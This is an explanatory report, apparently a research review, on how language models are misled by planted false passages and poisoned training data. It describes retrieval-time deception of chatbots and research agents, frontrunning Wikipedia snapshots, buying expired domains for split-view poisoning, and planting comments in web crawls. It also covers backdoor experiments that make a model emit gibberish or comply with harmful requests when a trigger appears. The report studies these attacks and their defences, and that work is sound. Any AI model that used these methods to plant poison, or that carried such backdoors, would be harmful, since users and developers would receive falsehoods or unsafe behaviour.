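Suppose a chatbot searches for tonight's last ferry and finds one page, which gives a time of 19:30. The page may be correct or a hoax, and the chatbot has only the text and its own memory to judge by. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) puts models in this position with 3,629 questions about dated news events, about half of which happened after the models' training.

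### One question, three passages

One of the questions asks whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to run the US health department. (The answer is Xavier Becerra.) For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report:

- a true passage that supports the correct answer
- a false passage that supports a plausible wrong answer, here Julian Castro
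- an uninformative passage that doesn't contain the answer.

The researchers first asked each model the question without any passage, to see whether it already knew the answer. They then showed it one passage at a time. In the ordinary prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. They tested the models on both true and false reports of the same event, which the audits of deployed chatbots did not do.

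The 1,827 earlier questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The 1,802 later questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. A sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only the later questions.

### Before and after the cutoff

These are the results with the ordinary prompt:

| Model | Earlier events: adopted the planted answer | Later events: adopted the planted answer | Later events: answered correctly from the true passage |
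|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 resisted more than half of the planted answers about earlier events but very few of those about later ones. The last two columns show that the models could barely tell planted answers from true passages. A discerning model would have a low figure for planted answers and a high one for true passages, but each model's two figures are within 11 points of each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the fewest planted answers but was also the least likely to accept a true report, so it was more cautious than the other models but no more discerning.

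The models did worse on later events because they usually had no stored answer to compare with the passage. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3% to 10% of the later questions correctly. Missing knowledge had the same effect on earlier questions, where GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer to 33% of the questions it had got right by itself and 76% of the others. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini adopted the planted answer to 92–94% of the earlier questions they couldn't answer alone, about the same rate as on later events. For those three models, missing knowledge can account for almost all of the difference between the two periods.

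GPT-5.1's 76% is still well below its 92% on later events. A model that can't recall who got a job may still remember enough to rule out some candidates. The model may also have known some answers and missed them by chance, since the researchers asked only once. For an event after the cutoff, it usually has no such knowledge, and a well-written false passage looks like a true one.

### Asking the model to check

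A developer might try to prevent false adoption by asking the model to check each passage first. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told the model to decide whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer mainly from the passage or decline to answer.

| | Adopted the planted answer: ordinary prompt → checking prompt | Correct with the true passage: ordinary prompt → checking prompt |
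|---|---|---|
| **Earlier events** | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| **Later events** | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

On earlier events, the checking prompt made all five models adopt more planted answers and give fewer correct answers from true passages. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had named Becerra despite the false passage, but with the checking prompt it named Castro. When the passage was true, the models mostly lost accuracy by declining to answer. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 had answered 958 questions correctly whichever passage it was given. On 186 of them, the checking prompt made it both adopt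 the false passage's answer and decline to answer from the true one.

The harm came mainly from giving the passage priority. On 902 of the later questions, the researchers also told models to prefer the passage to their own knowledge, without asking for a check. False adoption rose in all five models tested, from 82% to 97% for o4-mini. The prompt that also asked for a check gave lower rates than this one, but only by 1.8 points for o4-mini, compared with 17.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts also differed in other wording, so these comparisons are approximate. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect with outdated documents when they told models to follow the document over prior knowledge.

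Asking a model to state its own knowledge, compare it with the passage and answer again doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers tried this on 31 later questions that o4-mini had answered correctly until it saw the checking prompt. In one, it had correctly given 14 October 2025 as the date Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, but switched to the passage's date in 2028. With the new instructions, it still gave the planted answer to 27 of the 31.

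On later events, the checking prompt reduced false adoption in three models, mostly because they declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting 247 planted answers, but it declined to answer 243 of those questions and got only four right. Declining is better than repeating a falsehood, but the prompt also lowered Claude's accuracy on true passages by 15.6 points while reducing its false adoption by 10.7 points. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on true passages fell by 19.3 points and its false adoption by 4.4. This tradeoff looks even worse if most of the new pages a chatbot retrieves contain no planted claims.

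### Warning the model about planted passages

Another prompt, called Adversarial-Aware, warned models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge over it. On earlier events, it cut GPT-5.1's false adoption from 33% to 13% on questions the model could answer alone and from 76% to 54% on the rest. False adoption also fell in the other four models, and every model's accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

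For later events, Lai and Huang tested this prompt only on o4-mini, using the 902-question set. False adoption fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. That is a better trade-off than the checking prompt's, but o4-mini still adopted three-quarters of the planted answers. The model had known more answers to the later questions than any other model, so the others might gain less.

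The prompt may also cause errors that this test can't measure. It told models that a passage contradicting their knowledge was "likely wrong". That is usually good advice about whom Biden nominated in 2020, because the answer can't change. But the same advice could lead a model trained when the last ferry left at 21:00 to reject the correct new time of 19:30. Before using such a prompt, a developer should test it on facts that have changed since the model's training.

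The FutureBench results have other limits. Each model saw one passage with no named source, date or link, while a chatbot usually sees several pages and their addresses. A model wrote all the passages, so they may be more fluent and uniform than real web pages. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers and no human checked its judgments, although GPT-5.1 agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how often the chatbots of late 2026 would be fooled.

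### Confidence and implausibility

An older study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), measured in more detail how a model's memory protects it. The study took 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by different amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, in adults with agitation. The correct figure in the reference was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. GPT-4o adopted the document's figure when it was changed to 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

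Models generally adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from their own. They were also less likely to prefer the document when they were more confident in their own answer. The drop was 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer.

Someone planting a false ferry time can get around both protections by choosing a believable time for a route the model knows little about. Implausibility can also make a model doubt a true claim, as with the report of Maduro's capture. For recent news, a model often has no answer of its own to be confident in. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document.

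Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers with and without the document, and chose the one with the higher confidence relative to other answers of its type. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where either the document or the model's memory was right. Errors from following a wrong document fell by about two-thirds, but errors from ignoring a correct one quadrupled from a low level.

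### Can newer models spot a fabricated article?

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked four newer models directly whether news passages were fabricated. They collected real news from 2026, had another model write articles about invented events, and showed each passage separately, with the date.

| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
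| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

Suppose a search tool fetches 1,000 articles and 10 are fabricated. At the average rates, the models would flag nearly all 10, but also about 450 of the 990 genuine ones. Only about 2% of the flagged articles would be fabricated, and removing every flagged article would discard almost half of the genuine ones.

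In Zhang and Stadie's tests, models flagged fabricated articles twice as often as genuine ones and let almost no fabricated ones through. These figures suggest that models have some ability to tell the two apart, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that they can't. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could therefore rank articles by suspicion fairly well, but they couldn't judge where to set the cutoff without being told how many fakes to expect. Some of this ability may come from recognizing machine-written text, and an attacker can easily get past the filter by changing one figure in a genuine article.

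The models also rarely acted on their suspicions. Zhang and Stadie had them forecast share prices and the answers to prediction-market questions, such as who will win an election. Among forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from a fabricated article, that single article reversed 82% of those about share prices and 74% of those about prediction-market questions. The models' written reasons included doubts about whether the event was real in only about 4–6% of cases.

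Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with impossible statistics. In their test, four colleagues in a workplace chat disagree about a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. One colleague supports an unusual estimate with a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed that claim alone, it identified the flaw every time. But when it read the whole chat and gave its own estimate, the impossible statistics moved it almost as much as valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other colleagues) to 1 (following the one with the statistics), it scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

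The researchers then gave models a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that it made the models more skeptical in general rather than more discerning, but this fits only some of the models. The checklist lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. It lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 and 0.18. Specific instructions can therefore help some models, but a developer would seldom know in advance which flaw to name, and a plain falsehood, such as one about a ferry, would contain no statistical flaw.

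### Does the source make a difference?

A model that can't judge a new claim by its content could judge it by its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred claims from government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations.

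These preferences would help against an anonymous hoax, but an attacker can attribute a planted page to an impressive source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents (systems that run many searches and write a report) false documents attributed to institutions with high, medium or low authority. A document's authority and style both affected how often the agents adopted its conclusion in their reports. Across their tests, one false document raised the average adoption rate from zero to 54.7%.

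A source's past accuracy is harder to fake, provided the system keeps the record itself. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use past accuracy when two sources disagree. In its invented scenarios, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

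| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-6 Sol always favored the source with the better record, while Qwen3.8 27B identified that source almost every time but gave it no extra weight. Instructions can narrow this gap. For the related Qwen3.5 27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the shift from 1 point to about 26, and organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. A system that tracks how often a site's past reports proved correct should therefore give the model that record and explain how to use it, although a new site, like the ferry blogger's, would have no record.

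### Agreement between sources

Other pages could help a model judge a new claim even if it knows nothing about the source. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with 15,476 articles about invented subjects. Several articles supported the truth on each question, and models could search and read without limit. Placing one false article at the top of the first search's results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model made an average of 6.6 searches and other tool calls, barely more than the 6.5 it made without the false article. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample of people was small, but their scores show that the articles contained enough evidence to answer the questions.

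*DRNOISE* (2026) found equally large drops in newer models when the truth took more work to establish. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of business records lead to the correct supplier, but no single record names it. Adding one short article that named the wrong supplier cut GPT-5.4's accuracy across 100 such tasks from 82% to 16%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. The agents often found some of the true records but accepted the article's answer without checking it against them. General instructions to verify helped only partly. Real news is often vulnerable in the same way on its first day, when the facts are scattered across several pages and a hoax can state its answer in the headline.

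A model that does compare pages also needs to know whether they are independent, because a hundred copies of one hoax are still one source. Experiments have given mixed results on how well models do this. Schuster and colleagues showed models a table of facts from a government body and a conflicting table from a social media user. The models tended to prefer the government's table, but repeating the user's table reversed that preference. Attributing a single copy of the table to two social media users did not reverse it, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people making the claim.

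The newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better. Seeing a report twice shifted Qwen3.5 27B's choices by only 2 points. Getting the same evidence from a second person shifted them by 6 points, and separate evidence shifted them by a further 59. That further shift was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. But in these scenarios the models were told where each report came from. Web pages often omit their sources, and someone who plants several pages has good reason to make them look independent.

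Searching more widely makes a system more likely to find both the truth and the hoax. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. Because these systems search from many angles, they retrieved the fabricated article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a single search. Reading more genuine articles alongside it did help. When the researchers made sure that the systems read the fabricated article, one system reversed 54% of the share forecasts that had opposed it, compared with 80% for simpler forecasters that read only five passages. But this benefit depended on the model, and the same system reversed 96% when it used Grok 4.20.

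That system also has a supervisor, a final model that reviews the forecasts of ten others. In 29% of the attacked runs, the supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. It could replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high, so these warnings rarely changed the result. A developer could instead have the system lower its confidence whenever a claim has only one source. That would have weakened the effect of the fabricated article, but also that of the blogger's correct page.

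## How can an attacker time content to enter training data?

Suppose somebody edits the Wikipedia article about a ferry line to falsely say that the last boat leaves at 23:00, and another editor removes the error 40 minutes later. Developers often train language models on a *snapshot*, a copy of all Wikipedia articles that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. If the snapshot process copies the ferry article during those 40 minutes, the false time stays in that file permanently, and anyone who trains on the file years later still gets it.

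*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this *frontrunning poisoning*, because the attacker acts just before the copy is made. It is a form of data poisoning, which means placing content in training data to change what the trained model says or does. The researchers used Wikipedia's public records to estimate how often it would work, and made no edits themselves.

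### Too early or too late

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each run took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so researchers could use the timing of one run to predict when each article would be copied in the next. For most articles, their predictions were accurate to about half an hour. The true copying times were uncertain by about as much, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could predict them to within an hour.

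An attacker can fail in two ways. An edit that comes after the process has copied the article misses the snapshot, and an edit that comes long before gives other people time to remove it:

*chance of success* = *chance the edit comes before the copy* × *chance nobody removes it before the copy*

An earlier edit is more likely to be in place before the snapshot is taken, but also more likely to be reverted by then. To estimate how quickly edits are reverted, the researchers searched 18 months of edits for comments containing words such as "revert" and measured the time since the previous edit. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour. Combining the two chances, they estimated that 6.5% of articles could have carried a malicious edit into a snapshot.

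That is much lower than 32% because the researchers counted every doubtful case as a failure. They treated an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the process might have copied the article and lasted until the latest. They also assumed one attempt per article, and their method misses false edits that nobody removed.

The 6.5% is better read as a cautious estimate of how often a single edit would succeed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US agency wrote with the FBI and other security agencies, presents it as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. But to poison that much, an attacker would have to edit every article on the site, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before then. Someone who cares about only one article, such as the ferry line's, could try again at the next snapshot, but would then reach only the developers who use that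 snapshot.

Non-English editions of Wikipedia are often more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 of them and found 22 easier to poison than the English edition, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Non-English datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

A Wikipedia edit that other editors accept needs no timing. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects. Their edits follow Wikipedia's rules but still count as planted content in this report, because the group wants readers to notice the subject. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) gave a small Llama model extra training on 118 passages from the group's edits. (Gnauck belongs to the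 group.) The model predicted animal welfare text 32% better than one they had trained on unrelated Wikipedia passages.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from such edits when it sees little else during the extra training. It doesn't show how much the edits matter among billions of other pages, and the researchers measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells people. A defence that waits for editors to remove bad edits wouldn't stop these, because editors have no reason to remove them.

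### An old address with new content

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. Months or years can pass between the day the maintainers list an address and the day somebody downloads from it, and an attacker can change the content in between. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *split-view poisoning* because the maintainers and the downloader see different content.

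The easiest way to change the content is to buy an expired domain, as some web spammers do. The dataset still lists the domain, so the buyer can put new content at an old and trusted address.

Split-view poisoning doesn't require precise timing. The attacker owns a domain and can wait for people to download from it, whereas a frontrunning attacker needs an edit to last until a particular moment. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000).

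Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, someone with $1,000 could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images, because the list had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains expired during that time.

The researchers then tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of 20 targets and left the captions unchanged. For ten of the targets, they tried to make a model mislabel one chosen picture, for instance as an apple, and succeeded six times. For the other ten, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded about nine times.

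These results concern image models. Most text datasets store the text itself, so later changes to a page don't affect existing copies. An attacker has to get the text onto the page before a crawler collects it.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is also a much smaller part of training data than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues report that it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. In Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents, although developers often give it extra weight. Nearly all the other documents come from Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web.

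In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach that larger part by leaving comments on other people's sites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how many comments get through each of three stages. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers swapped their own text into stored copies of pages that already had comments, then ran the tools that dataset builders use.

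| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the dataset's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The last row is the product of the others (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013). The 5.5% is also a product, because 28.8% of pages passed simple rules on length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality score.

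The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, a similar rate to pages with planted ones. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival didn't improve significantly. It is reassuring that rewording helped so little, but the results also mean that the filters do little to separate planted comments from ordinary ones.

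Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes. Like the 6.5%, this is a success rate per attempt, so an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that total. A smaller campaign could still matter if a few hundred documents are enough to change a model, a question for the next section. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset.

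The estimate is also probably too high. The 3.4% counts all pages that have comments, whether or not a stranger can post one. In the researchers' breakdown, only about 23% of pages with comment systems accept comments without an account. If an attacker used only those, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further. But a comment on a neglected blog may stay there for years, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the crawler will come.

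### Why do advertisements fail?

Graf and colleagues found that advertising text almost never reaches the dataset, even though anyone can pay to have it appear on thousands of established sites. When a page first loads, it contains an empty space and a short program that fetches the advertisement, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the program. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files.

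Some crawlers do run such programs, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with one that does. About three-quarters of the slots then held an advertisement inside a frame from another site, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all topic links generated by Google and stray code, not text written by advertisers. Advertising networks adopted these frames for other reasons, and protection from data poisoning is a side effect.

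### How much of the effect survived later training?

Planted text that gets into the dataset may not change the finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text that included short exchanges favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then asked new questions and checked which company's name the model assigned a higher probability in the answer. Models trained without planted text assigned the attacker's company the higher probability 52–55% of the time.

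The next step was instruction tuning, which further trains a model on example conversations to teach it to act as an assistant. These conversations contained no planted text. The table shows how much stronger the preference was than a clean model's when planted text made up 0.1% of the initial training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Before instruction tuning | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
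| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The planted text affected all the models about equally at first, but instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger ones. The remaining effect in the two largest is so small that it could be due to chance. The planted exchanges in the table carried labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily catch. Without any labels, the same text had no remaining effect at 1.3 billion parameters.

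A hundredth as much planted text still raised the largest model's preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after. That smaller amount is closer to what an attacker could plant through comments. HalfLife's 0.13% is a share of pages, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so they would make up a far smaller share of the text.

These results suggest that a mild preference planted through comments would mostly disappear from a finished chatbot, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of poisoning. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues cite it as evidence that such behaviors can persist through later training. That would make sense, because ordinary example conversations are unlikely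 to contain the trigger, so later training would rarely correct the response.

### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to protect snapshots. The first is to copy articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day Wikimedia will copy the ferry article, but not the hour. The average malicious edit to English Wikipedia lasts 2.5 hours, about a tenth of a 24-hour run, so it would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. An attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts would succeed more often.

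The second is to take the snapshot, hold it for a set time, and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the file. The reversions must come from trusted editors, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete correct text. (A later section looks at the value of waiting more generally.)

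A one-day wait may be too short for quieter wikis. A Wikimedia engineer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, measured how long reversions took across all of Wikimedia's sites and years. Only 55% came within 48 hours, and 13% took more than a year. These figures include edits undone for any reason, so they don't show how long vandalism lasts. In some small Wiktionaries (the foundation's dictionaries), over 99% of reversions came in a later month than the edit, which looks more like bulk maintenance than a response to vandals. Still, the figures suggest that the waiting time should vary with how closely people watch a site.

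Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it, but the public record since then shows no sign that the foundation has adopted either defence. Snapshots became monthly in January 2026 and a new export system began to replace part of the old one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's task tracker. The entry mentions neither random order nor a review period. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* attributes the change to the new system's ability to guarantee a level of service.

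English Wikipedia now offers attackers one snapshot a month instead of two, though the schedule is still public. The new snapshot system builds its files from a database of past edits, so the timing that Carlini and colleagues measured may not apply to it. But Wikimedia has no plan to retire the old system's file of current article text.

Developers still have reason to use these files. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service for companies, advises that a snapshot is usually fine for the main phase of training. In 2025 the service added scores that flag missing or doubtful references. These scores could help a developer spot an unsourced ferry time, but they don't stop an attacker from timing an edit.

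### Hashes and their cost

To defend against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that a dataset's maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Whoever downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes don't match.

Maintainers took up this defence more readily. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. When a reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, the researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

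Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless material. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the online images that didn't match had probably just been resized or saved in another format. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore loses two-thirds of the dataset, which is why LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional.

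*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing its own copies of the images, which it can do because they are in the public domain. Copyright prevents most datasets from doing the same.

A hash is also the wrong tool for facts that change, because it shows only whether a file is the same as when the maintainers listed it, not whether its contents are true. If a dataset listed the ferry company's old timetable, a hash check would reject the corrected one, and it would accept a hoax that was there from the start. A hash can't help with a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot either, because the falsehood is already in the official file.

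Comments and ordinary web pages are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to compare against. The NSA recommends accepting a claim only if it appears on many sites, but the Pravda network's thousands of articles per claim would easily pass that test. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. A dataset builder could also remove all comments, but that would lose genuine discussion.

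### Has anyone carried out such an attack?

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, and the NSA's 2025 guidance calls both attacks viable threats but describes no case. The Pravda network is a real attempt to influence AI systems, but it relies on publishing many articles, and nobody has shown that it timed them to reach a snapshot or a crawl.

The search for past attacks has been limited. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since being listed in a dataset. In Conceptual Captions 3M, among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, far too many to inspect, so they checked a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious.

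Frontrunning would be easier to investigate. Wikipedia keeps a public record of when people make and undo most edits, so researchers could check whether editors removed unusually many false statements shortly after a snapshot copied them. An attack through an expired domain leaves less evidence because many dataset maintainers never kept the original images.

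## Does it matter when in training a falsehood is learned?

A model learns from its training data in small batches, one after another, so a page with a false ferry time has a place in the training order as well as an age. Developers usually shuffle the data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from web text, so a page from last month can come before one from 2009.

The order in which a model learns from texts matches their age more closely when a developer updates an existing model by training it further on newly collected text. But a new crawl also contains old pages. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with crawls from after their knowledge cutoffs. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in those crawls had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Developers may also put text late in training because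 of its quality rather than its date. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues note that the open model OLMo2 finishes pretraining on a smaller, curated mix.

### The same facts in two orders

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) separated the effect of training order from the effect of the information's age. They invented 25,000 people and wrote dated records of each one's life from 2000 to 2024, in which birthdays stayed fixed and employers changed. They then trained small models on the same records, either in date order or shuffled.

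The models trained in date order did well on the period they had just seen but forgot earlier ones, while those trained on shuffled records could answer questions about every period. In date order, neighboring records about a person usually name the same employer, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. In a shuffled set, a record from 2005 may sit next to one from 2020, and only the year shows which employer is right.

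The researchers next taught each model new facts, such as that somebody's employer had changed from Google to PepsiCo. Models trained in date order needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn them. These models often started further from the new answer, but each step moved them much more. The truth of the new facts could not have affected this, because the people and their jobs were invented. A model that is easy to correct is therefore probably easy to mislead as well, although the experiment used models with at most 682 million parameters and very uniform text.

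### How many planted documents does pretraining take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest pretraining experiments on data poisoning up to then. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

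The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute planted content.

The figure of 250 documents is less alarming for the short comments discussed in the previous section. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 comments would contain far less text.

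Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so the poisoned documents also have no competition in the training data. A false departure time for a busy ferry route would compete with every page that gives the correct one, and might need far more than 250 copies to be learned. In a data void, where few pages cover the topic, a small number of copies might be enough. Souly and colleagues did not test either case.

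One experiment tested whether the position of the poison in pretraining matters. It used three saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end. Each copy was trained on the same amount of poisoned text, which contained a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. The later copies had seen more clean text, but it didn't protect them.

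Later training does matter. When the researchers kept training the last copy on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly overall, at a roughly logarithmic rate that was fastest at the start. In pretraining, then, a falsehood is about as easy to plant early as late, but a late one is followed by less clean training that could weaken it.

False facts seem to fade in a similar way. In the older experiments of *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), models quickly forgot much of a false fact once it stopped appearing in training, and then the forgetting leveled off. Even when a model had seen the fact only ten times, it still remembered some of the fact's main words after 10,000 more training steps.

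### Fine-tuning gives a different answer

The data for fine-tuning, the later training that includes instruction tuning, is harder for attackers to reach because developers write it or buy it from contractors instead of collecting it from the web.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Some of the examples were poisoned, and taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Here the order made a large difference:

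| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Spread randomly | Most successful | About the same |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 or more | Ineffective |

The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. Developers commonly lower it as training proceeds, which explains the last row, because the model was barely changing when the poisoned examples arrived. Poisoned examples at the start of training could affect the model, but the clean examples that followed gradually removed the effect.

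One comparison doesn't fit this account. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even with a constant learning rate. The researchers suspect that the clean examples had made the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

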